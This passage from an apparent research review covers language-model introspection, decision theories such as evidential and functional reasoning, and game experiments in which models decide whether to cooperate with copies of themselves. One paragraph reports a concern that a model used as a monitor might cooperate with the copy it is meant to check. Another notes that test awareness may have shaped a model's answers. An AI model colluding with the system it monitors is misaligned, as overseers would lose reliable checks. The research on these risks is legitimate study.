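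The same intervention also affects answers unrelated to introspection. Keeling (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, reports that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects, and less likely to express spiritual belief. Removing the refusal pattern reversed these changes without harming the models' ability to reason about what other people think.

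A model's denial that it has inner states is poor evidence about whether it has them, because training may have produced the denial. But a model that stops denying them hasn't necessarily become more accurate, since it may also attribute a mind to a river. Researchers can tell whether removing the denial has improved the model's self-reports only by comparing trials with and without an injection into its activations.

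### Training models to detect injections

Fine-tuning can also teach detection directly. Hahami and colleagues mention an experiment in which this worked for models with about 7 billion weights, but warn that high accuracy may come from a shortcut. Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their study because training may give a model a new mechanism for this one task, which would reveal little about the abilities it had before.

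The researchers who studied the default "No" got a clearer result from a more modest kind of training. They trained a bias vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's activations in every trial, and it substantially improved detection. Because the vector is the same with or without an injection, the information about whether there was one has to come from the model itself. The training improves how the model uses that information, and perhaps how readily it reports it.

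The improvement would matter more for agents if it carried over to other self-reports. An agent almost never needs to tell its user that someone has injected a concept into its activations. Reporting that it had guessed an answer or abandoned part of a plan would be more useful. Lindsey suggests training models on some introspective tasks and measuring whether they improve on others. A model that gets better at detecting concepts but not at locating them or judging its confidence has probably learned a narrow skill.

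### Shiller's reassessment

Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026) reviews a year of work on concept injection and repeats the published experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller, whose questions had earlier inspired one of Lindsey's controls, also examines the relation between accurate answers and models' tendency to deny having mental states, and how much of the evidence other explanations can account for.

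Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can produce much of the appearance of introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. This conclusion depends on Shiller's explicit assumption that we shouldn't take for granted that current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who expects training to produce it, for example because models benefit from checking their own intended words, could see the same mixed results as early signs of a real but unreliable ability.

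Shiller doesn't claim to have settled the question. The most plausible candidates for introspection are the largest commercial models, and outsiders can't alter their activations, which is why Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude. But similar behaviour in open models now has explanations that don't involve introspection, so Shiller argues that researchers with special access have to show that their models are different.

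Researchers at Anthropic could do this with existing experiments: give Claude the gaslight prompt and all three options, ask it to find one altered sentence among ten, and stop the injection before Claude names the concept. They could also use newer models, since all those in Lindsey's study came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a current Claude model could reliably tell tampering from an odd prompt where Llama and Qwen could not, that would be direct evidence of a difference between them.

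## Why knowing one's own reasoning can change a cooperation problem

An agent that knows how it makes decisions may also know something about other agents that decide the same way. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, two companies' agents share a cluster of computers. Each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The argument for defecting depends on the assumption that agent A's choice carries no information about agent B's. That assumption is doubtful if both companies use the same model with the same instructions, because the reasoning that leads A to its choice will probably lead B to the same one.

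### The case for cooperating with a copy

Two exact copies that always choose alike can only get 2 points each or 1 point each. A can't get 3 by exploiting B, because if A defects, so does B. An agent that cares only about its own points should therefore cooperate. It doesn't need to trust B, make a deal or expect to meet B again. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, associate the argument with evidential decision theory, which they trace to a 1965 book by Richard Jeffrey. On this theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best evidence of a high payoff. A therefore estimates B's chance of cooperating separately for each of its own choices. If that chance is *p* when A cooperates and *q* when A defects, A expects

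cooperate: 2*p*

defect: 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Cooperating is better if *p* − *q* is greater than 1/2. For an unrelated agent, *p* and *q* are equal and A should defect. For an exact copy, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so A should cooperate.

### The case for defecting anyway

Under causal decision theory, which David Lewis set out in 1981, an agent should consider only what its action causes. A's choice has no effect on B's, and B may have finished before A starts. The similarity between the agents helps A guess what B chose, but defecting gives A one more point whatever B chose.

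Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains the two theories with Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the second. A nearly perfect predictor has put the million in the second box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents that take only the second box average $990,000 and agents that take both average $11,000, so an evidential reasoner takes only the second. A causal reasoner takes both, because the contents of the second box are already fixed and the first box adds $1,000 either way. In the prisoner's dilemma, a copy of the agent plays much the same role as the predictor.

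Evidential reasoning does worse in a case called XOR blackmail, which Claude Mythos 5 worked through in one of Anthropic's tests. An agent gets a letter demanding $100 million. The sender predicts perfectly and writes only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal that will cost the agent $150 million, or the agent will pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so an evidential reasoner pays. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. If the chance of a scandal is 1 per cent, an agent that always pays gets the letter whenever there is no scandal and loses $100.5 million on average. An agent that always refuses gets the letter only when there is a scandal and loses $1.5 million on average.

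Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recommends cooperating with a copy of oneself and refusing to pay the blackmailer. The agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer everywhere that procedure runs. Two identical calculators show the same product for 4,837 × 6,291 although neither affects the other, so it makes little sense to imagine only one of them changing its answer. An agent facing an exact copy can likewise treat their two choices as a single decision. In the blackmail case, a policy of refusing to pay causes no scandals and prevents most of the letters.

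The dispute is about what A may hold fixed when comparing its options. A causal reasoner can accept that two evidential reasoners get 2 points each and two causal reasoners only 1 each, but will add that either evidential reasoner could have got 3 by defecting while the other cooperated. An evidential reasoner will answer that this was impossible because the other agent was a copy. That answer is more convincing when the two agents run the same computation than when they only have similar records.

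### How similar is similar enough?

Two agents built on language models are exact copies only if they have the same model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same prompt. Few agents that meet will be that alike. Kundu and colleagues therefore define a b-similarity equilibrium, in which *b* is one agent's estimate of the chance that, if it changes its strategy, another agent will change its own in the same way.

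All the agents start with the same strategy *s*. An agent that considers switching to *s*′ expects each of the others to play

*b* · *s*′ + (1 − *b*) · *s*

which means that each switches too with probability *b* and otherwise stays with *s*. The starting strategy is an equilibrium if no switch would raise an agent's expected payoff on that assumption.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents cooperate and get 2. If A switches to defection, B follows with probability *b*, which leaves A with 1, and otherwise keeps cooperating, which gives A 3. A expects

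*b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*

This is less than 2 only if *b* is greater than 1/2. Now suppose both agents defect and get 1. An agent that switches to cooperation expects 2*b*, which is more than 1 only if *b* is greater than 1/2. So mutual cooperation is stable and mutual defection isn't when *b* is above 1/2, and the reverse is true when *b* is below 1/2.

The threshold falls when cooperation is worth more. If each agent gets 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, mutual cooperation gives each agent 5 points, defecting alone gives the defector 6, and *b* only has to exceed 1/5. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change the threshold.

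*b* is different from the rate at which agents agree, although the two are easy to confuse. If two agents each toss a coin, they agree half the time, but their choices are unrelated, so *b* is 0. If B copies A with probability 1/2 and otherwise tosses a coin, they agree 75 per cent of the time. An agent that takes "60 per cent similar" to mean a 60 per cent chance of making the same choice should therefore defect, but one that takes it to mean *b* = 0.6 should cooperate. A record of agreement can also provide no evidence about *b*. Two agents that have defected in every game so far have always agreed, but nobody has seen what either would do if the other cooperated.

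At *b* = 0, the definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibria in which everyone plays the same strategy, because the others never follow a switch. At *b* = 1, everyone always follows, and the only equilibria are the shared strategies that pay everyone the most. Between these extremes, Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the agents can lose. With *n* agents, the payoff in equilibrium falls short of the best shared payoff by at most

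*R*(1 − *b*^(*n*−1))

where *R* is the gap between an agent's highest and lowest possible payoffs, and *b*^(*n*−1) is the chance that all the others follow. With *b* = 0.9, the limit is 10 per cent of *R* for two agents but 61 per cent for ten.

This is a worst case, and larger groups don't always do that badly. In one of the paper's games, each of three agents can keep one unit or put it into a common pool, which grows by half before the agents share it equally. Contributing is the only equilibrium once *b* exceeds 1/2, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma. With ten agents and the same growth, each agent gets back less of its own contribution, and by the same reasoning the threshold rises to about 0.63.

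Some games have no equilibrium of this kind. Kundu and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which each player gets 1 for a tie, 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. If both always play rock, each gets 1. A player who switches to paper gets 2 if the other stays with rock and 1 if the other follows, so switching is better for any *b* below 1. If both choose at random, wins and losses cancel, and each averages 1/3 from ties. A player who switches to always playing rock still averages 1/3 if the other keeps choosing at random, but gets 1 from a certain tie if the other follows. Switching is therefore better here too, and they prove that the same is true of every other mixture. Symmetric games with two players and two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma, always have such an equilibrium.

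Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how language models reason about similarity, and don't claim that an ideal agent should follow it. A causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as only a correlation will defect at any value of *b*.

### Cooperation that a causal reasoner can accept

A different design avoids the dispute by moving the choice to an earlier stage. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine two people who each submit a policy, such as a program, to play for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how differently the two policies make this decision. Submitting a more selfish policy changes that number, and the other policy reacts to it. This influence is causal, so even a causal reasoner may have a reason to submit a cooperative policy.

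In the paper's example, each policy gets 3 if both cooperate, and a policy that defects alone gets 4. The other payoffs stay at 1 and 0. Each policy cooperates if the difference it sees is no greater than its threshold. That difference is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each gets 3.

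Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.8. Both policies now receive a difference of 0.2 plus noise, so the first player cooperates 60 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. On average, the first player gains 0.4 points from its own defections but loses 0.6 from the other player's, so its average score falls to 2.8. With the payoffs from the shared cluster, the gain and the loss would be equal.

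Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in this example, such as when both thresholds are below zero. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with a suitably chosen measure of difference, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. Some of these outcomes are unequal, such as one where one player always cooperates and the other defects a third of the time. With more natural measures, under which a policy differs least from its own copy, the best equilibrium in games like the prisoner's dilemma is unique and gives both players the same payoff.

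Earlier proposals had each program read the other's entire code, which is hard for neural networks because one of them would have to take in a network at least as large as itself. A single number is much easier to handle. But policies that started at random and repeatedly adapted to each other generally didn't learn to use it and ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation after first being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

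The two theories also differ in whether an agent needs self-knowledge. A submitted policy needs none, because something outside it measures the difference and the policy only has to respond to that measurement. An agent that reasons from *b* during the game has to judge whether its own switch would be evidence that the other agent would switch too.

### What the agent has to know about itself

To make that judgement without outside help, A must know how it decides and have grounds to think that B decides the same way. Knowing that both run on the same model isn't enough, because one company may have told its agent to be generous and the other may have told its agent to win by any means. A may not even be able to tell that they share a model, since the models Variengien questioned recognised their family but not their version.

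The similarity also has to apply to the decision at hand. Two agents may write in the same style and give the same answers about chemistry, yet differ about whether to exploit a partner. Kundu and colleagues ran into this problem when their first prompt told a model only that it was a certain percentage similar to its opponent. Some models took this to mean similar style or values, some a correlation between answers, and others the chance that both drew their answers from the same distribution. The final wording specified how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem.

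Earlier experiments give little reason to expect models to do this comparison well. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves were almost as accurate for other models, and the models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own behaviour were no better at coordinating with their copies. An accurate score from an outsider could replace some of this self-knowledge, but the agent would still have to recognise whether the score was relevant to its decision.

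Too much self-knowledge could also remove an agent's reason to cooperate. Suppose A knows that its model cooperates in 70 per cent of runs on this exact prompt, and that chance alone decides which runs those are. A then expects its copy to cooperate with a probability of 70 per cent, whether A itself cooperates or defects. So *p* and *q* are both 0.7, and even an evidential reasoner should defect. The two copies' choices are linked through their reasoning, since an argument that raises A's probability of cooperating from 70 to 90 per cent should raise its copy's as well. The case for cooperating therefore depends on A knowing how it reasons while still being uncertain what it will conclude.

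### Can an agent predict the choice it is making?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can assign a probability to an action while deciding whether to take it. According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that it can't, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek argue that it can.

*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) critically examines Spohn and Levi's main argument against assigning probabilities to one's own options while deliberating. The argument is about betting. Someone who thinks that rain is 70 per cent likely should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, so we can infer the probability from the price. But suppose a ticket pays 10 points if A cooperates. A can buy it for 8 and then collect by cooperating, even if it had been leaning strongly towards defection. The price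 A will pay depends on the profit from the bet and on how much it values its options, so we can't infer a probability from it. Spohn and Levi also argue that such probabilities would be useless, because an agent chooses by comparing its options, not by forecasting which one it will pick.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects both kinds of argument and suggests several uses for these probabilities. The betting argument does seem too weak. It shows that a bet on one's own choice interferes with the probability it is meant to measure, but the probability can exist even if this way of measuring it fails. Such an estimate could also be useful. For example, an agent deciding whether to take on a dull, week-long job has reason to consider how likely it is to quit partway through.

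In Rabinowicz's weak version of the thesis, an agent that is making a choice can't give any of its options a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In the strong version, it can't give them probabilities at all. Levi defended the thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, but rejected Rabinowicz's weak version as false and not weak enough.

The argument for cooperating with a copy doesn't depend on who is right about the strong version. The number *b* is the chance that B switches if A does, and A can estimate it without knowing how likely A itself is to switch. But if A is already sure that it will defect, it has no clear way to work out what its cooperation would show about B. Some of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested reasoned roughly that defection is the dominant action, that their copy would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. They used their similarity to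 the copy to predict its choice but treated their own as settled, so they never compared the two outcomes open to them.

A separate run of the same model can still forecast what A will do, as in the experiments on self-prediction, because that run isn't making the choice.

### Which theory models favour

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of problems like Newcomb's to test what language models understand about decision theory and which answers they prefer. Some questions have an agreed answer, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. Others ask what the model would do where causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Models that did better on the first kind of question favoured evidential decision theory more often on the second. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

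In June 2026, Anthropic reproduced the result with newer Claude models and found that both understanding and agreement with evidential decision theory increased when the same model spent more computation on its answer. Differences in training between older and newer models are therefore less likely to fully explain the pattern.

"Evidential" may be the wrong name for the trend. The dataset scores answers only for agreement with causal and evidential decision theory, and functional decision theory usually gives the same answer as the evidential one. Anthropic looked at 102 responses in which Mythos 5 had worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that this was the evidential answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that this was the causal answer, and it chose that answer in 10. So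 the model chose what it took to be the functional answer in 100 of the 102 responses.

One of those cases was XOR blackmail, in which Mythos 5 refused to pay. It also recognised the problem, named the paper it came from and noted which answer seemed to be expected. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may have influenced such answers. A model trained on the literature can give a sophisticated reply without being able to predict how it would decide in a case that was not in its training data.

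Anthropic cites a 2026 article in which Alex Mallen argues that training might instead push models towards causal decision theory, because many reinforcement learning methods select the actions that cause a model to get a high reward. A model could then endorse evidential reasoning in a questionnaire and still defect against its copy when points are at stake.

Anthropic tracks these attitudes because models that reason evidentially may cooperate with their own copies without communicating. Other agents might find such models easier to cooperate with, but if a developer uses one copy to monitor another, the monitor might cooperate with the copy it is supposed to check.

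## Experiments with copies and similar agents

Researchers have had models play the games to see what they do when points are at stake. In most of these experiments, researchers tell a model that its opponent is similar or identical to it, then record whether its choice changes. A change shows that the model uses this information, but the model could do so without knowing anything about how it reasons.

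### Defection without information

Recent models nearly always defect when they play a prisoner's dilemma once and know nothing about the opponent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. All the recent models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length first.

In the traveller's dilemma, one of the related games, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. When both charge 5, either can earn 6 by charging 4 instead. The same reasoning leads them from 4 to 3 and then to 2, where each earns only 2 dollars.

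The prompt told the models to maximise their own points, so they were partly just following instructions. They could also cooperate when it served their interests, and did this much more often when Tewolde and colleagues let the players agree on payments that depended on their actions, or let a mediator with a published plan decide for them. The models mostly justified these choices by self-interest too.

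### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

Kundu and colleagues added a similarity score to a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the shared-cluster example. In this first experiment, they made up the scores, which ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They also told each model that the other agent saw the same score and that both agents still wanted to maximise their own points. Each of the nine models gave a probability for each action ten times at every score.

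| Model | Response as the score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from defection to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Moves to full cooperation over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Moves from defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all above that |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects |
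| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every level, with a slow rise in cooperation |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. They don't seem to have cooperated out of kindness. When another model sorted the written reasoning by argument, the player's own payoff was important in every model's reasoning, while the two players' total payoff hardly appeared. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of the responses. Written reasoning doesn't always show what determined a choice, but changing the payoffs provided a separate check.

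If a lone defector still gets one point more than the reward for mutual cooperation, raising that reward from 2 points to 5 lowers the threshold for cooperating from 50 to 20 per cent, and raising it to 10 lowers the threshold to 10 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma started cooperating at much lower scores in these games, and reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10 and 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold at 50 per cent, made no clear difference. Simply becoming friendlier on reading "similar" would not explain this pattern.

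The models' choices also depended on what they thought a dissimilar opponent would do. Suppose a model reads "70 per cent similar" as a 70 per cent chance that the opponent makes the same choice, and assumes that it otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points on average and defecting earns 1. But if the model assumes that the opponent otherwise does the opposite, defecting earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 points, while cooperating still earns 1.4. Cooperating earns more when similarity is above 50 per cent on the first assumption and above 75 per cent on the second. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the first was much more common.

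Claude Haiku may have returned to defection because it reasoned that a copy would also recognise defection as the dominant action. It made this argument in some of its responses at 80 and 100 per cent. By this reasoning, the more alike two agents are, the more certain each can be that the other will defect.

### Changes of wording and number

Some models cooperated only when the prompt used the word "similar". An opponent that is 20 per cent different is 80 per cent similar, but Gemma stopped cooperating when the prompt gave the score as a difference, unless the difference was zero. Claude Haiku defected at every level. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much the same with either wording.

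The size of the payoffs can also affect how models respond to instructions. *More at Stake* (2026) tested five models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative. The game's structure doesn't explain this change, because the incentives stayed the same. A model's rate of cooperation in one version of a game is therefore weak evidence about its general character.

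When Kundu and colleagues removed the points and only ranked the four outcomes from best to worst, the models usually recognised the game, filled in the standard payoffs from memory and calculated with those. Their defection without a score could therefore be a memorised textbook answer. Memory is a weaker explanation for the earlier switch in the games with larger rewards, because the models had to work out a new threshold.

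In the three-player game, where contributions to a common pool grow by half, most models cooperated much less. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude stopped contributing. Only Gemini contributed often, starting at a score of 60 per cent.

Kundu and colleagues point out that if each of the other two players has a 50 per cent chance of following, there is only a 25 per cent chance that both will, but they don't both have to follow. A player gets back half a unit from its own contribution and half a unit from each of the others, so if each has a 60 per cent chance of following, it can expect 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 units for the one it gives up. By the calculation the models used with two players, Gemini was right to contribute and the other models were too cautious.

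### Scores based on coin tosses

Kundu and colleagues tested whether five models notice when a score is irrelevant to their decision by telling them which test the score came from. The tests included decision theory, moral dilemmas, personality and career interests. In one control, an outside process tossed coins for each agent, and the score was the share of tosses that matched.

The models cooperated at about the same levels whether the score came from questions about decision theory or from a survey that asked how much they would like to drive a bus. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated scores from coin tosses as noise, though at a score of 100 per cent they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively. Gemini and Claude responded to the coin-toss scores much as they did to the others.

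The prompt may have caused part of this. After describing the coin tosses, it still said that the other agent's "decision-making" was, for example, 80 per cent similar to the model's own, and that this figure measured how similarly the two reasoned about strategic problems. A model that cooperated might have relied on this claim instead of working out that coin tosses couldn't support it. The prompt also told the models to think hard about how important the test was, so they had a reason to notice the contradiction. A version that reported only the share of matching tosses would show how many models mistake coincidence for similarity.

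In the first experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Merely mentioning similarity may therefore be enough to prompt some models to cooperate. People can react in a similar way. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

### Scores based on real answers

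To see what would happen with real similarity scores, Kundu and colleagues gave five models 150 questions from each of four tests. They measured similarity by the share of matching answers, and also by asking a model to read another model's answers, reasoning or both and judge how similar the two models were. The judging model couldn't see its own answers, so it would have had to predict them to judge accurately.

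The scores were high, between 62 and 99 per cent, except for the share of matching answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The models often gave different answers to these but still judged each other to be similar. They may be right, because two agents can reason alike and make different errors. But the judgements depended more on the model making them than on the model being judged, which suggests that they revealed little about the second model. The models also judged each other to be less similar when they saw the answers without the reasoning, perhaps because explanations by different models read much alike.

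The models then played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents that always defect get 1 point each and two that always cooperate get 2. The table shows the average points per player.

| Test | Matching answers | Model's judgement from answers | Model's judgement from reasoning | Model's judgement from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
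| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.57 | 1.62 |

Most of these results are far better than constant defection, and the best match those achieved with contracts in the earlier study by Tewolde and colleagues. But the score most obviously relevant to the game, the share of matching answers about decision theory, led to less cooperation than the scores for personality and moral dilemmas.

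The averages also don't show which models gain. GPT-5.4 mini always defected in the first experiment. If it does so here and the other four models always cooperate, the average over all 25 pairings, including each model with itself, is 1.8, the highest figure in the table. GPT would then average 2.6 points and the others 1.6. GPT would do best by ignoring the score, and the others would lose to it because they had judged it to be similar to themselves. A score that measured how the agents respond to similarity would have revealed this difference. The researchers designed such a test but didn't use it in this last experiment.

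### When the opponent has the model's own name

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) compared how models play when told their opponent is "another AI agent" with how they play when the prompt gives the opponent the model's own name. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent and was split equally. If both contributed everything, each got 16 points. But a player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, so within a round it always scored more by keeping its points.

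GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, so the prompt telling a model that it was playing itself was false. Each model was also instructed to prioritise the collective good, its own payoff, or neither. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told it was playing itself, averaged over the three instructions its partner could receive. In the second study, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning.

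| | First study, collective | First study, selfish | Second study, collective | Second study, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.3 |

In the first study, three of the models contributed more to a supposed copy when given selfish instructions and less when given collective ones, although Claude's drop was small. The rise fits the argument for cooperating with a copy, but the drop doesn't, because that argument is no reason to contribute less. Long and Teplica suggest that the models with collective instructions may have been wary of defection by an opponent with the same abilities.

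Llama seems to be an exception. It contributed 1 to 2 points less when Qwen was under collective instructions and 2 to 3 points more when Qwen was under selfish ones, whatever Llama's own instructions were. Qwen also contributed less in the first case and more in the second, so Llama may have been responding to Qwen's play rather than to the name. The first round gives cleaner evidence, because over 20 rounds each model's contributions depend on the other's. In that round, the name changed contributions by 2 to 3 points for every model except Llama.

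The opposite effects of the two instructions mostly disappeared in the second study. The researchers changed three things at once, so the results don't show which change was responsible, but the repeated name is a plausible explanation for the earlier effects. Claude sometimes commented on the repetition in the first study. In one game it complained of a "SEVENTH reminder" about the rules and its opponent, and in another place it wondered what "the human" wanted by repeating them. Such remarks appeared in only a few dozen of 18,000 rounds, all of which included the name. They still suggest that the reminder made the model suspicious. If so, part of the effect was a reaction to the experiment.

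In the third study, four actual copies of the same model played together under the same instructions. Under collective instructions, Claude and Qwen gave more when they knew the others were copies, by up to about 2.5 points for Claude. This reversed the result of the first study. Under selfish instructions, Qwen also gave more, while Llama gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. A model's own name evidently affects its behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect vary.

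### Shared identity or shared reasoning

A model can know who its opponent is without knowing whether that opponent will reach the same conclusion. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions, Za, Panos and Čuhel told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and separately varied whether that player was the same model or a stranger. Models cooperated with a stranger whose choices matched their own as much as with a copy whose choices also matched.

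This agrees with the theory, in which only the link between the two decisions matters. It may also help explain the unstable results with names. If the prompt gives only a name, each model has to predict whether a copy will act as it does, and a small change in wording might change that prediction. However, the models needed no self-knowledge in this experiment, because the prompt stated that the decisions were linked.

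In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had agents work out for themselves how similar they were to each other. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents saw either a full record of their earlier games with each other or a record of how each had played against the same computer-controlled characters. Agents that planned ahead consistently settled on cooperation in simplified social dilemmas.

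After repeated games with the same partner, an agent might cooperate only because the partner has cooperated before. The design with computer-controlled characters rules out this explanation, because the two agents haven't dealt with each other. If they still cooperate, they must be using some other clue, and the similarity of their records is an obvious candidate.

Meulemans and colleagues explain the cooperation with a model they call the embedded Bayesian agent. The agent treats itself as part of the world it is trying to predict and is uncertain about how it makes decisions. When it considers cooperating, it learns something about how it decides, and therefore also about a partner that seems to decide similarly. The argument for cooperating with a copy likewise requires both some knowledge of how one reasons and uncertainty about the conclusion. But the cooperation alone doesn't show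 that language models represent themselves this way. They might make the same choices by noticing that two records look alike.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) uses a different game to measure self-awareness directly. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 67, and no sensible player should guess more than that. If nobody does, the target can't be above 44, and if everyone sees this too, it can't be above 30. Repeating the argument brings the limit ever closer to 0. Zero is the equilibrium, because if everyone else guesses 0, no other number can win.

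When players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, zero usually loses against people, because they stop reasoning after a step or two. Someone who expects random guesses averaging 50 will guess 33, and someone who expects others to guess 33 will guess 22. A player's guess therefore shows how many steps the player expects the others to reason.

Kim tested 28 models with three descriptions of their opponents: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". Each model completed 50 trials with each description, for a total of 4,200. A model counted as self-aware if it guessed significantly lower against both kinds of AI than against humans, and no higher against models like itself than against other AI models. Twenty-one of the 28 models met these criteria. The table shows the median guesses of six models.

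| Model | Against humans | Against other AI | Against AI "like you" | Self-aware, according to Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 | No |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The main difference is between guesses against humans and guesses against AI. Among the 21 models that passed, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI, while changing "other AI models" to "AI models like you" did not lower the typical model's median. A model can produce the large difference just by believing that computers are better than people at this kind of reasoning. That belief is about AI in general and doesn't require a model to compare itself with other AI. Kim notes that humans most often guess between 22 and 33, so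 a guess of about 20 is sensible against them and doesn't show a low opinion of people.

Some models also fail the test for reasons unrelated to self-awareness. GPT-4.1 nano failed because it always guessed 0, and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed because its last guess was half a point too high.

Most models guessed slightly lower on average against opponents like themselves, which Kim takes as a sign that they rank themselves above other AI. But self-knowledge requires the ranking to be right, and for GPT-4o it seems to be wrong. Against other AI models, GPT-4o's guesses averaged 12.6, compared with about 8.6 for all 28 models. Its copies therefore guess higher than AI models in general, so GPT-4o should have raised its guess when it learned that its opponents were like itself, but it lowered its guess to 11.6.

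Thirteen of the 28 models typically guessed 0 against any AI. This is a good choice against copies that also guess 0, but it is also the textbook answer to this game. A better test would be to ask a model to predict the average guess of its own copies and of several other named models, then compare the predictions with their actual guesses. If the model predicted its own copies' guesses more accurately than an outside model could, that would be evidence of self-knowledge.

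### Matching and differing

Similarity helps two agents that have to make the same choice. If two copies of a robot lose radio contact and must meet at one of three doors, each can choose the door that seems most obvious, and the other will probably choose the same one. But if they have to search different rooms and each chooses the most obvious one, they will probably both search the same room.

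In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both situations. They told 13 models that the other player was the same model, then had two copies of each play once without communicating. Two were frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 were open models with at most 14 billion weights. The researchers rotated the labels of the actions so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't be mistaken for coordination. They scored results on a scale where 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the result of the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and −1 is the worst possible result.

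Many of the open models did well when they had to match, but several that had positive scores in the matching games scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. In the simplest game that rewards differing, two players each get a point only if they choose different actions. A score of −0.5 in that game means that both copies put about 85 per cent of their probability on the same action, so they did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

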